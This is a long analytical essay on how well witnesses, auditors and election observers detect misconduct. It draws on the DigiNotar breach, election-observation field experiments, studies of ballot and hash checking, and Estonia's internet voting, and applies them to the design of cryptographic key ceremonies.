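The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware security modules, in a room behind double doors, a hand scanner and a PIN lock. In 2011 an intruder obtained fraudulent certificates without entering the room. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT for the Dutch government, reconstructs the attack. The intruder broke into outdated web servers on 17 June, reached the network with the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and obtained a certificate covering Google's websites on 10 July.

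An employee had to insert a smart card and enter a PIN to activate a key in the HSM. But DigiNotar left some keys active all the time so that its servers could automatically sign lists of cancelled certificates. The intruder controlled those servers and could send his own requests, which the HSM signed like any others. An HSM can prevent someone from copying a key, but it can't detect whether an intruder controls the computer sending it requests.

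DigiNotar's staff discovered fraudulent certificates on 19 July, after repairing a routine check that had stopped working. They cancelled the ones they found but missed the Google certificate. An attacker used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, probably by first sending false DNS answers. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted a warning he had received from Chrome, Google's own browser, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. Other browsers would have accepted the certificate because its signature was valid.

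Fox-IT eventually counted 531 fraudulent certificates and couldn't rule out more. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post.

Better witnessing of key creation would not have stopped this attack, because the keys were genuine. Witnessing might have helped later, when staff activated the keys. DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had inserted the smart cards, the intruder had tampered with logs on the servers, and the HSM deleted its own logs whenever it was switched off. Fox-IT could rule out misuse of only one group of keys, because the smart card for that group had reportedly been in a vault throughout.

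A paper record of each activation, signed by two people, would have been out of the intruder's reach. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that an offline record of the cards could have shown that some keys were inactive and therefore safe. Such a record would have limited the damage but not prevented it, because the keys that were always active would still have been suspect.

### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

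Browser makers have since withdrawn trust from authorities with no known hack. On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. *Google Drops Trust in Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock Root Certificates* (Doyle, 2025) lists the reasons as repeated compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) states the general rule that an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it.

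According to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), Chrome's cut-off applied only to certificates issued after 31 July 2025, so websites with older ones had time to find another supplier, whereas DigiNotar's customers had days. Withdrawing trust gradually makes the threat easier to carry out, but it suits a careless authority better than a hacked one, because the older certificates that Chrome still accepts from a hacked authority might include forgeries.

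The two companies failed in how they issued certificates and responded to their mistakes, so a better-attended ceremony years earlier would have made no difference. Both had to undergo yearly audits, yet Google acted on the pattern of incidents it had observed over the previous year. Google also has an internal system for monitoring authorities' compliance, which *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) mentioned when Chrome dropped another authority, Entrust, the year before. Public logs of certificates, which a later section describes, now let anyone do some of this monitoring.

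These cases don't show that key creation is safe, because a copied root key leaves no trace until the thief uses it. The known failures are a sample biased toward fraudulent or badly made certificates, which outsiders can find. They can't show whether auditors have prevented thefts at ceremonies or whether nobody has attempted one.

### Is a paid auditor a good witness?

The Forum requires the auditor to have expertise in both security and auditing, to be independent of the authority, and to have a legal or professional duty to follow a code of conduct. BDO's staff could study the script in advance and check who had access to the backups, which nobody in the public seats at El Segundo could do. The same firm can return for the yearly audits, when it may notice that a safe's access record doesn't match what it saw at the ceremony.

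Auditors also face liability, though perhaps less than their reputation for it suggests. The Forum requires them to carry at least $1 million of professional insurance, which is about $3.35 for each address affected by the DigiNotar attack. Users would have had trouble claiming even this, because auditors typically address their reports to the authority's management, not the public.

DigiNotar had passed its audits. On 1 November 2010, less than eight months before the break-in, PricewaterhouseCoopers' *Certificate* (2010) confirmed that DigiNotar's management system met the European standards for issuing certificates. The certificate was valid for three years, subject to yearly checks. In an earlier report on DigiNotar, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) had cautioned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that its conclusions might not hold in the future. These caveats are fair, but they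 give a browser maker little to act on.

Schultze (2011) asked in a Mozilla mailing list discussion, *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, whether Mozilla should keep accepting reports from DigiNotar's auditor. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, saw three possible explanations: the audit criteria had gaps, DigiNotar had hidden something, or the auditor had done poor work. The published one-page statement did not show which was right. A former auditor doubted that outsiders could ever find out, arguing that only other auditors had the expertise to review an audit and that they had an interest in protecting the profession.

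The authority also chooses and pays its auditor, which makes this worse, because an auditor who finds too much may lose a customer. Lucas Adamski, also writing on the list, thought too many auditors looked just hard enough to appear thorough. He proposed that Mozilla suspend an auditor for six months if a client it had given a clean report was hacked, for twelve months the second time, and for life the third. This would give auditors a reason to be strict, but it would also punish good ones for attacks that no reasonable audit could have foreseen, and some auditors might stop accepting the riskiest authorities as clients.

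Schultze preferred to make authorities disclose more of the audit itself. Mozilla is now moving that way, fifteen years after the discussion. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, it will require a Detailed Controls Report in which the auditor explains how each control works, how they tested it and what exceptions they found. A draft policy from Apple (2026) would introduce a similar report from the same month.

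These reports will accompany the yearly audits, so an authority's account of its key ceremony could stay as brief as it is now. Publishing the script and the recording would fill that gap more cheaply, because outside experts could then check the auditor's work without being paid by anyone involved. ICANN has published footage of its own ceremonies without any known theft, which would count against any objection from authorities that such footage would help burglars.

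## Does observing an election change how it is run?

Neither ICANN's clean record nor an auditor's report can show whether operators would have behaved differently with nobody watching. To find out, a researcher would have to send witnesses to randomly chosen key ceremonies and compare them with the rest. There are too few ceremonies for that, and copying a key leaves no trace that the researcher could count. Political scientists have run such experiments on elections, where officials also follow a written procedure in front of outsiders. One election has hundreds or thousands of polling stations, and cheating often shows up in their results.

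### Who observes, and on what terms

Candidates and parties send agents to protect their own votes. Citizen groups send volunteers who are supposed to favour no party, and foreign governments and international organisations send missions. Observers can usually watch the voting and counting, question officials and report what they saw, but they can't intervene. In Ghana, for example, they may talk to officials but not help or interfere. Observers therefore have about as much power as a witness at a key ceremony.

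The *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005) sets terms for foreign observer missions. Its first 23 endorsers included the African Union, the UN Secretariat and the Carter Center, a US non-profit, and the number has since risen to 55. A host government must give observers access to every stage of the election and all the technology, without asking them to sign secrecy agreements, and must let them publish freely. It must also accept that a mission "may not certify technologies as acceptable", so observers who are shown a voting machine aren't thereby approving it. Missions should refuse money from the government they are observing, whereas certificate authorities pay their own auditors.

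Foreign observers must have no stake in the outcome, but the Declaration also supports access for party agents because they have a great deal at stake and will look hard for anything that hurts their side.

No government has to invite election observers. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde describes how Guyana's president announced on the radio in 1980 that foreign observers would be welcome. A local human rights group promptly invited a team from Britain, and the team's leader called the election "fraudulent in every possible respect". Observers soon found that they needed formal accreditation to work properly, which a host government can refuse.

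### Less fraud where observers went

Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election in *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007) and gives the details in a later book. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent 233 observers to the first round. Its staff didn't know how any polling station was likely to vote, and gave each team a list of stations that would spread the teams across the country. The incumbent, Robert Kocharian, whose government was behind most of the fraud, averaged about 54% of the vote at stations without observers and 48% at stations with them.

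The lists weren't truly random. Observers reached 70% of the stations in Yerevan, the capital, but only 26% in the region of Shirak, so a candidate who was unpopular in the capital could have done worse at observed stations even if there was no fraud. When Hyde adjusted for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, where Kocharian came from, the gap shrank only from 5.9 to 5.5 points.

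In the run-off two weeks later, Kocharian's share was about 2 points lower at observed stations. At stations that observers had visited only in the first round, it was still about 4 points lower, perhaps because officials expected them to return. Some people still cheated in front of observers, who reported significant irregularities, including ballot-box stuffing, at more than a tenth of the stations they visited.

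For Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, Enikolopov, Petrova and their co-authors randomly assigned independent observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations, according to their paper's abstract, reprinted on the blog Election Updates. The ruling party, United Russia, officially won 46.6% in Moscow, and the observers' presence lowered its share by 10.8 points at the stations they watched, as reported in Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013). Random assignment makes it unlikely that the party was simply less popular at those stations. Fraud could have added more than 10.8 points to the party's share, because observers may not have prevented all of it.

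In a second experiment on the same election, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016, *Election observer effects*) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities. They found only small effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote, much smaller than those in the Moscow experiment. Fraud may have been rarer in those cities, or officials may have relied on methods that worked whether or not observers were present. The Moscow figure is therefore a poor guide to what observers achieve elsewhere, even in the same election.

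The US aid agency USAID (2022) also reached mixed conclusions when it evaluated the Russian citizen group Golos. It found little evidence that Golos observers had prevented ballot stuffing. However, polling stations with Golos observers recorded lower vote shares for United Russia than others in the same neighbourhood, and were less likely to report a turnout of 100%. The observers' presence may have had an effect, or they may have gone to stations where the party was already weaker.

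Observers can also change behaviour when nobody is stealing votes. For Indonesia's presidential run-off in 2004, Hyde gave Carter Center teams random lists of villages to visit. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, received about 6.5% more votes in listed villages than in unlisted ones, although the teams reached fewer than a quarter of the listed villages. In the villages they did reach, Hyde estimated an increase of 32%. Her opponent's vote hardly changed, which doesn't fit the idea that observers had stopped his side from cheating.

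Hyde's explanation is that many polling stations were closing early. Observers often said or implied that they would return for the close, so officials kept the stations open until the legal closing time, which gave Megawati's less eager supporters more time to vote. Hyde proposed this after seeing the result, and nobody has tested it separately. If it is right, observers made honest but careless officials follow the rules, which is probably what witnesses do at most key ceremonies.

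### Where the fraud went

A party that can't cheat at an observed polling station may cheat at another instead, which also misleads researchers who compare the two. Suppose two stations would each have had 10 fraudulent votes, and an observer at one causes the party to move all 10 to the other. The observed station now has 20 fewer fraudulent votes than the other, so a simple comparison would suggest that the observer greatly reduced fraud, although the total hasn't changed.

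Moving fraud to unobserved stations could have made little difference in Moscow, because observers covered only 5% of the stations. Even if the party had moved every fraudulent vote that observers deterred to the other 95%, the average there would have risen by only about half a point. In Armenia, observers covered more than 40% of stations in the first round, and displacement could explain up to two-fifths of the gap between observed and unobserved stations. Hyde suggested that the observers may have caused the run-off, because Kocharian missed an outright win by only about half a point. But if his supporters had moved all the deterred fraud to other stations, his national total would have been the same without observers.

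*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Ichino and Schündeln, 2012) reports an experiment designed to measure displacement. Before Ghana's 2008 election, the Electoral Commission expected to register 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million. Some people had lost their cards and registered again by mistake, but the two main parties also accused each other of bringing in supporters to register illegally. A party that plans to stuff ballot boxes needs the extra names because turnout would otherwise look suspicious.

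Ichino and Schündeln worked with CODEO, a coalition of Ghanaian citizen groups. They randomly chose 13 constituencies to have observers and 26 to have none, then sent observers to about a quarter of the electoral areas within the 13. The observers arrived unannounced and stayed for an hour or two on their first visit. A simple comparison showed no clear effect. When the researchers accounted for each area's distance from an observer, they found differences in how much the voter register had grown since 2004.

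| Electoral area | Growth compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, with no other observed area within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observed, with one other observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| Unobserved, with no observed area within 5 km | 4.1 points lower |
| Unobserved, with one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

Among unobserved areas, registration grew by 2.7 points more where there was an observer nearby. This suggests that party agents, who had vans and phones and could easily travel a few kilometres, were taking people to the next registration centre. The drop of 4.1 points across whole constituencies is less certain, since a difference that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. Overall, Ichino and Schündeln estimated that observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, so they did more than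 shift registrations to other centres.

Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment in Ghana's 2012 election, summarised in Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*. They assigned 1,000 CODEO observers to cover 30%, 50% or 80% of the study's polling stations, depending on the constituency. Nobody outside CODEO knew where an observer would be until the polls opened. The researchers looked for ballot boxes that held more ballots than voters had cast, and for stations with more voters than names on the register, so they could detect fraud without relying on an observer's opinion.

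Observed stations were about 60% less likely to show either sign of fraud. Even where many stations had observers, overvoting at unobserved stations rose by only 13% on average. In closely fought constituencies, fraud fell even at stations without observers, but in the strongholds of the two main parties, much of it moved to unobserved stations. The researchers suspect this is because party agents in strongholds have better information and more people to call on. A chip factory is more like a stronghold than a contested constituency, because one company employs everyone and controls all access.

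### Hidden methods and friendly observers

An experiment that compares observed and unobserved polling stations can't detect cheating that affects both equally. If the government controls television, or someone in the capital alters every station's total, the two groups will still look alike. A small gap may therefore mean that there was little fraud or that the fraud happened elsewhere.

Hyde argues that governments that cheat in elections choose their methods with observers in mind. Governments that want foreign aid or approval have to invite observers, because refusing now looks like an admission of guilt. Dishonest governments therefore invite them too and try to hide the cheating. When observers start looking for the new methods, these governments look for others. The same could happen with key ceremonies. If buyers came to expect witnesses, every chip maker would invite some, so an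 invitation would no longer help buyers tell which makers are honest.

Some governments also invite observers they can rely on to approve their elections. Hyde's main example is Russia, which in the late 1990s began a campaign accusing the OSCE's observers of bias and inconsistent standards. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, began sending its own missions, which praised blatantly fraudulent elections and contradicted the OSCE. In 2003 a Russian non-profit appeared with the same name as the CIS's monitoring arm, CIS-EMO, but claimed no connection to it. It issued almost identical reports, apparently so that governments could cite two endorsements.

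Hyde found such tactics hard to test statistically and relied mostly on examples. These examples show that governments consider a friendly endorsement worth paying for, but not how many voters believe it. The experiments in Armenia, Russia and Ghana don't show this either, because they measured votes and registrations, not public confidence. Still, missions continued to issue negative reports as observation spread, so friendly observers haven't driven out the critical ones.

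Under the Declaration, endorsers should avoid missions that would lend legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic election. This protects their reputations, but it may leave only friendly observers at the worst elections. The Declaration doesn't bind organisations that haven't endorsed it, and newspaper readers may not know which ones have.

### Checking the result instead of the process

In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, much of the fraud took place after voting ended. Each polling centre posted its results on an outside wall and sent a copy in a tamper-evident bag to a provincial office, where officials spent about a month adding up the results. Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, had staff photograph the posted sheets and compared them with the figures the election commission later published. The figures should have been identical, but they differed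 in 78% of the cases the researchers could check. In one case, the posted sheet showed votes for several candidates, while the copy in Kabul showed no votes and a different manager's name.

The researchers also tested whether warning officials about a photograph would deter misconduct. On election day they delivered letters to 238 of 471 polling centres, chosen at random, telling the managers that someone would photograph the results the next morning. Candidates' agents stole or damaged election materials at 8.1% of the centres that got a letter, compared with 18.9% of the others. These agents were legally there to observe, so giving interested parties access carries risks. The letters also cut the vote of the best-connected candidate in each province by about a quarter, from 21 to 15 per polling station, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

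Staff managed to photograph only 20% of the sheets at centres with a letter and 15% at the others, and the missing sheets may well have been the worst. Callen and Long therefore relied mainly on published vote totals and reports of theft, which were available for nearly every centre.

In Afghanistan, fraud didn't move to nearby centres as it had in Ghana. The best-connected candidate received about seven fewer votes at a centre within a kilometre of one that had received a letter. A likely reason is that a manager who heard about a neighbour's letter couldn't tell whether a photographer would come to his own centre too, whereas party agents in Ghana could see an observer and drive somewhere else. The photographers in fact went to all 471 centres.

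Checking the sheets was also cheap. The project cost just over $100,000, or about $200 per centre. The largest foreign mission spent around $10 million and reached about 85 centres, at nearly $120,000 each. A foreign mission does much more than copy down results, but it would have needed people in every provincial office for a month to see what a photograph could show.

A photograph can't show whether officials counted the ballots correctly. Risk-limiting audits, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, address that problem. Officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong enough evidence that the announced winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit would fail to correct a wrong result.

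Suppose machines report that one candidate beat another by 55% to 45%, and keep a record of how they read each ballot. For the loser to have won or tied, the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots, because each vote credited to the wrong candidate changes the margin by two votes. A randomly chosen ballot would have at least a 5% chance of revealing an error. The chance of checking 59 ballots and finding no errors would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. So if all 59 match the machines' record, the audit has met a risk limit of 5%, whether people cast ten thousand votes or ten million. With a margin of one point, the audit would need to check about 600 ballots.

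The choice of ballots to audit has to be unpredictable, because otherwise a cheat could alter only the ballots that won't be checked. Colorado, which in 2017 became the first US state to run these audits statewide, chooses the ballots at a public meeting. People from the audience take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a 20-digit number. A published program turns this number into a list of ballots, and anyone can run it and get the same list. Counties have to submit their voting records before the first roll, so nobody can correct only the records that will be checked.

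A member of the public at such an audit has to read the numbers on the dice and compare marks on paper with a printed record. They don't need to understand the voting machine or its software. Someone watching the process instead would have to attend thousands of polling stations, follow the ballots to the count, and recognise a trick they had never seen before. Germany's constitutional court, in a ruling that a later section describes, required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge.

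An audit is only as reliable as the paper records it checks. If officials stuffed the boxes, as they did in Armenia, the audit would confirm the stuffed result. It also can't detect the error if a machine printed the wrong choice and the voter didn't notice, which happens more often than one might expect. Somebody still has to watch the boxes and track the seals, but they have far less to watch than they would without an audit.

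### What carries over to key ceremonies

The experiments give good reason to expect witnesses to deter visible misconduct. An operator who might skip a bag check when alone will probably carry it out with ten people watching, just as Indonesian officials seem to have kept their polling stations open when observed. Deterring an insider from copying a key is harder, because the copying may leave no visible sign. If an insider who got caught would lose ten times what the copy is worth, any chance of detection above 10% should deter them. An observer can easily raise the chance of detecting ballot stuffing above that level, but if a doctored HSM leaks the key without any outward sign, the chance of detection is close to zero however many people are in the room.

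Displacement is likely to be worse with key ceremonies than it was in Ghana. Party agents there had to find another registration centre and drive people to it, without knowing for certain where observers would turn up. The dates of root key ceremonies are public, so an insider at ICANN knows when the witnesses will be gone. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* (2018) raises the same concern about elections, where officials may predict which polling stations observers will visit and commit fraud at others. The people who run a ceremony must know its date in advance, but witnesses could visit the safes unannounced between ceremonies and compare the bag numbers with the last script, so that an insider would face some risk of being caught on any day of the year.

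Signing resembles an election with an audit, because anyone can check afterwards whether the right file has a valid signature. Creating a key is different, because it leaves no record that anyone could check later to confirm the key stayed secret. Rolling dice in public, as Colorado does, wouldn't solve this problem. Colorado's number is meant to be public, but anyone who saw all the random numbers behind a private key could work out the key.

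The organisers could still use public dice to choose the equipment. If they bought ten identical HSMs, the audience could roll a die to decide which one would create the key, and independent experts could take the other nine apart. An insider who had tampered with one device would have a one in ten chance that it would be used. If the insider had tampered with all ten, the experts could find the tampering in the nine they inspected.

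## What can a witness without technical training detect?

Witnesses can deter an insider only from doing things the witnesses would notice. A lay witness, someone chosen without regard to technical training, can see that the number on a bag differs from the number in the script, but only an engineer can recognise a dangerous command. Neither can see the random numbers inside an HSM.

| | Anyone could see it | Only an expert would recognise it | Nobody in the room could see it |
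|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The seal number doesn't match the script | The operator sets up the HSM so that the key can leave it | Someone has altered the HSM's circuitry |
| Software | The hash on the screen differs from the printed one | The operator turns off a security check during a download | The laptop already had malware on it |
| Key | Only three people signed where the script requires four | The operator types a command that makes an extra backup | The random numbers were predictable, or a copy of the key has left the room |

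Organisers can let everyone check some of the facts that would otherwise need an expert. If the script prints each command in full, anybody can compare it with the screen, though an expert still has to confirm beforehand that the printed commands are safe. Checking the facts in the last column takes work before or after the ceremony, such as taking spare HSMs apart. Official certification of a device isn't enough to establish these facts, because certified devices have created weak keys, as a later section describes.

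### How often people notice an error in plain sight

People often miss things that anyone could see without training. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants chose candidates on a touch screen machine, which printed a paper ballot for them to check and feed into a scanner. The researchers had programmed the machines to change one of the 13 races on every printout, but told participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine.

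Of the 91 participants who got no prompt, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. The other participants got one of six prompts.

| Prompt | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
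| After printing, a question about whether they had checked each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the reminder after printing | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question after printing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The reminder after printing got 92% of people to look at the printout, but most of them still didn't report the error. They were presumably comparing the printout with their memory of 13 choices. The list let people check the printout against a written record, as a printed script would at a ceremony. However, the groups were small, and only the 86% result was clearly higher than the unprompted one. The researchers also picked the candidates on the list at random, so voters may have checked more carefully because the names were unfamiliar.

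Real voters seem to be no more careful. *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports what Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks observed at a polling place. Half the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots at all. The rest looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, or about a fifth of a second for each of the 18 contests.

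People detect errors far better when they are told to check for them. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), participants had to compare the printout with the list they had voted from and look for changes. They made four errors in 1,440 contests, and neither the length of the ballot nor the location of the change made a difference. An earlier paper, *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), reports that most voters can check their ballots but most don't. A witness who sits through a four-hour ceremony with no instruction to check anything is in much the same position as a voter who isn't prompted to check the ballot.

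Witnesses also have to speak up. In the Ann Arbor exit survey, 44 people mentioned a discrepancy, and five of them thought they might have made the mistake themselves. Three participants worried that they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election. A lay witness would probably find it even harder to interrupt a confident technician.

*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) is more hopeful, because malware that changed thousands of votes would have to go unnoticed by thousands of voters. In the earlier experiments it discusses, between a third and a half of participants noticed errors, and at that rate officials would see an unusual number of people asking for a new ballot. Bernhard and colleagues calculated the number of complaints for a contest with a margin of one percentage point, where an attacker has to change about five votes per thousand undetected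 to reverse the result. A polling place with 1,000 voters will get 20 complaints if voters catch 80% of the changes, but only about one, which officials would probably ignore, if they catch 20%.

A key ceremony happens only once, but several people watch it. If each of ten witnesses had a 6.6% chance of noticing a false hash, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 50%. If each had an 86% chance, at least one would almost certainly notice. Both results assume that the witnesses' lapses are independent, which is doubtful when they have all spent three hours in the same room.

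### Comparing hashes

At the root key ceremony, the most useful check for an outsider is comparing two versions of a hash. *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people compare key fingerprints, which are hashes of public keys. It showed 1,047 people recruited online a picture of a business card next to a phone, each displaying a fingerprint, and asked whether the two matched. Each person judged 40 pairs that counted towards the results. Four of these were attacks, in which the fingerprints differed only in half of the middle.

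| Format | How it begins | Mismatches missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (0–9 and a–f) | 18e2 55fd | 10.4% | 11.2 seconds |
| PGP word list | locale voyager | 8.8% | 13.0 seconds |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | ddrf l7nv | 8.5% | 10.2 seconds |
| Numbers | 2016 507 | 6.3% | 10.6 seconds |
| Common words from film subtitles | bates talking | 5.7% | 8.7 seconds |
| Generated sentences | Your line works | 3.0% | 12.3 seconds |

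The PGP word list has one word for each pair of hexadecimal characters, like the words that the Verisign representative reads out at ICANN's ceremonies. People missed slightly fewer mismatches with it than with plain hexadecimal, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They missed significantly fewer with sentences than with any other format except the common words. In a second experiment by the same team, people missed only 6.8% of mismatches in hexadecimal with the same spacing, so small differences in the table mean little. Spaces made comparison faster in that experiment, but not clearly more accurate.

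These results are for reading, and words may have a larger advantage when someone says them aloud and everybody has to keep the same pace. Reading aloud also stops people from checking only the two ends of a hash, as many do when left alone. An insider who can vary an unimportant part of a file needs about 280 trillion attempts to match the first six and last six characters. At ten billion attempts a second, which one good graphics card can manage, that takes less than eight hours. But those 12 characters correspond to only six of the 32 words, so the other 26 would still be wrong, and matching each further word would take 256 times as many attempts.

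A false hash at a root key ceremony should therefore be easier to spot than the near-copies in the experiment, but people at a ceremony have less reason to expect one. In a trial run, Dechand and colleagues found that participants who met frequent attacks became more alert and caught many more of them. In the main experiment, one pair in ten was an attack, whereas a crypto officer may attend ceremonies for years without hearing a wrong word.

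Other studies found worse results. *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) tested eight ways of displaying fingerprints, including pictures, on 661 people. The simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time with the best arrangement and 72% with the worst. Asking people to pick the matching fingerprint from several choices worked poorly. It gives them an active task, but they may settle for the closest match, which is the one the attacker has prepared.

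Most people also need to be told what they are comparing and why. In *When Signal Hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues asked people to check their contact's key in the messaging app Signal. Most failed, partly because the app was hard to use and partly because they didn't understand the purpose of the check. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) reports that 21 of the 28 participants, all computer science students, failed, so general technical training evidently didn't help much. A ceremony script can avoid both problems by stating which two strings to compare and what a mismatch would mean.

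A computer compares hashes perfectly, but then the witnesses have to trust the computer. Remote viewers can use their own machines afterwards to check anything that ICANN publishes. People in the room need to make the comparison themselves only when the operator is about to do something irreversible, such as signing a file.

### Inspecting seals

Seals are supposed to let anyone see whether somebody has opened a container. In Freedom to Tinker's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, the Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel describes watching his New Jersey polling place close in 2004. Poll workers were supposed to write the seals' serial numbers on the official report. A colleague obtained dozens of these reports, and about half had no numbers.

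The poll workers had an active task and a form to fill in, but the task still went wrong, apparently because nobody sent incomplete forms back. At a root key ceremony, the administrator reads the numbers aloud, so a missed check would be obvious to everyone present.

Appel, who examined the state's voting machines in 2008 as an expert witness in a lawsuit, mentions missing seals, incomplete inspection records and counties that reused serial numbers. A matching serial number is weak evidence that a seal hasn't been replaced if the manufacturer will print the same number twice.

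Checking a seal for tampering is harder than reading its number, although it looks like something anyone could do. In *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), Appel argues that inspectors need long training on each kind of seal, because without it they are likely to miss one that has been removed and replaced. Election officials could train their own inspectors, but the officials have an interest in the result, so Appel concludes that witnesses from the parties and the public would need the same training. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this. ICANN's crypto officers may gain some of this experience by returning year after year.

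Appel contrasts seals with voting in the 1890s, when witnesses from every party looked into the empty ballot box in the morning, stayed beside it all day and watched the count in the evening. A bell rang whenever someone put in a ballot. The witnesses needed no seals because the box never left their sight. Witnesses at a key ceremony could watch a hardware security module (HSM) this way for an afternoon, but not for the months it spends in a safe.

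One reader of Appel's post suggested that at least three witnesses each choose and apply a seal, then check it themselves later. The witnesses would then not have to trust the officials' seals, and each would have to learn about only one kind. Another reader objected that a witness could falsely claim to have found tampering, but a single complaint would be suspicious if the other seals were intact. The scheme requires the same witnesses to come back, or at least to leave their successors good photographs.

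### What experts saw in Estonia

Estonia's internet voting system offers a test of what expert observers add. Its procedures resemble a key ceremony. Officials set up the servers in public a week before the election, film the work and publish the videos. An HSM holds the private key that decrypts the votes. In October 2013, Estonians cast 133,808 votes online, 21% of the total.

*Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Halderman, Hursti and colleagues, 2014) lists what a research team found after four of its members attended as accredited observers and the team reviewed nearly 20 hours of official video. Some of the findings required no expertise to notice. The rules required two operators for updates and backups, but on 14 October one employee did the work alone, arriving with the update discs and leaving with the backups. The computer on which staff prepared the voting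 program for the public had a shortcut to a gambling site on its desktop. Workers typed passwords in view of the camera.

An untrained viewer would probably have missed other lapses. Staff downloaded software over an unencrypted connection, and switched off a security check while downloading the program meant to verify the election software. When the server that stored the votes displayed a message that its drives had changed, a possible sign of tampering, they bypassed it.

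Observers in the room saw things the videos missed, because there was often only one camera for two or more screens. During one update, a server showed an error while the camera was following another screen. The operator quickly cleared the message, but the observers had seen it. On another occasion, a worker cleared an error and then asked the observers to leave the room so that others could have a turn. The observers could have studied the message later if a camera had recorded it, so a ceremony needs at least one camera per screen.

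The researchers also showed that a perfect recording cannot rule out tampering that happened before filming began. They built a copy of the system, put malware on the equipment, and then filmed themselves following the official videos step by step. The malware gave their election a false result. They found no evidence that anyone had done this in a real Estonian election.

Officials rejected the criticism. Priit Vinkel, the head of the Electoral Committee, told ERR News (*Government Calls Group's Criticism of National E-Voting System Unfair*) that the report was unhelpful, that his staff already knew about and were addressing everything in it, and that its timing was suspicious, days before voting opened for the European Parliament. The National Election Committee said in a statement, which the researchers quote in *Our response to the National Election Committee's statement*, that six elections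 had passed without an incident that affected the result, that the attacks were not feasible in practice, and that it had safeguards to detect them. Officials also pointed to regular updates and public test votes, according to the news report *IT experts urge E-stonia to drop Internet voting* (2014).

The claim of six clean elections is weak, because an attack of the kind the researchers described might leave no trace. The complaint about safeguards is harder to judge, because the committee did not disclose the details. Officials had some reason to question the observers' neutrality, because Tallinn's city council had paid their expenses in 2013 and the city's mayor led an opposition party that had tried to end internet voting. Doubts about the observers don't affect lapses that are visible in the officials' own videos, which is one advantage of publishing the videos.

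Estonia kept internet voting after the lapses, and Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues (2014) reported that more than 30% of ballots were cast online. In 2015 the OSCE found that Estonians had a high degree of trust in the system and that officials had run it efficiently, though it recommended publishing the full audit reports and keeping records at every stage. Public trust evidently doesn't depend on whether experts approve of the procedures, so it is poor evidence that the procedures are sound.

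### Designing a witness's job

The clearest lesson from the experiments is to give witnesses an active task and something to compare against. One witness might have a card with last quarter's bag numbers, and another the hash that Verisign sent. The ballot experiments tested this directly and it worked well, but nobody has tested it at a key ceremony. Each witness should write down what they see before learning whether it matches. The organisers can then tell whether anyone has skipped a check, which they couldn't do if witnesses only had to nod.

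Giving each witness only a few checks also seems sensible, but the evidence is mixed. In Ann Arbor, people were more likely to notice a changed race near the top of the ballot, perhaps because those races were more prominent. Kortum and colleagues found that longer ballots made no difference when people had instructions to check everything. Neither experiment lasted four hours. If fatigue does matter, organisers could assign each check to two witnesses and let everyone rest between checks. If each witness independently missed 8.8% of mismatches, both would miss fewer than one in a hundred.

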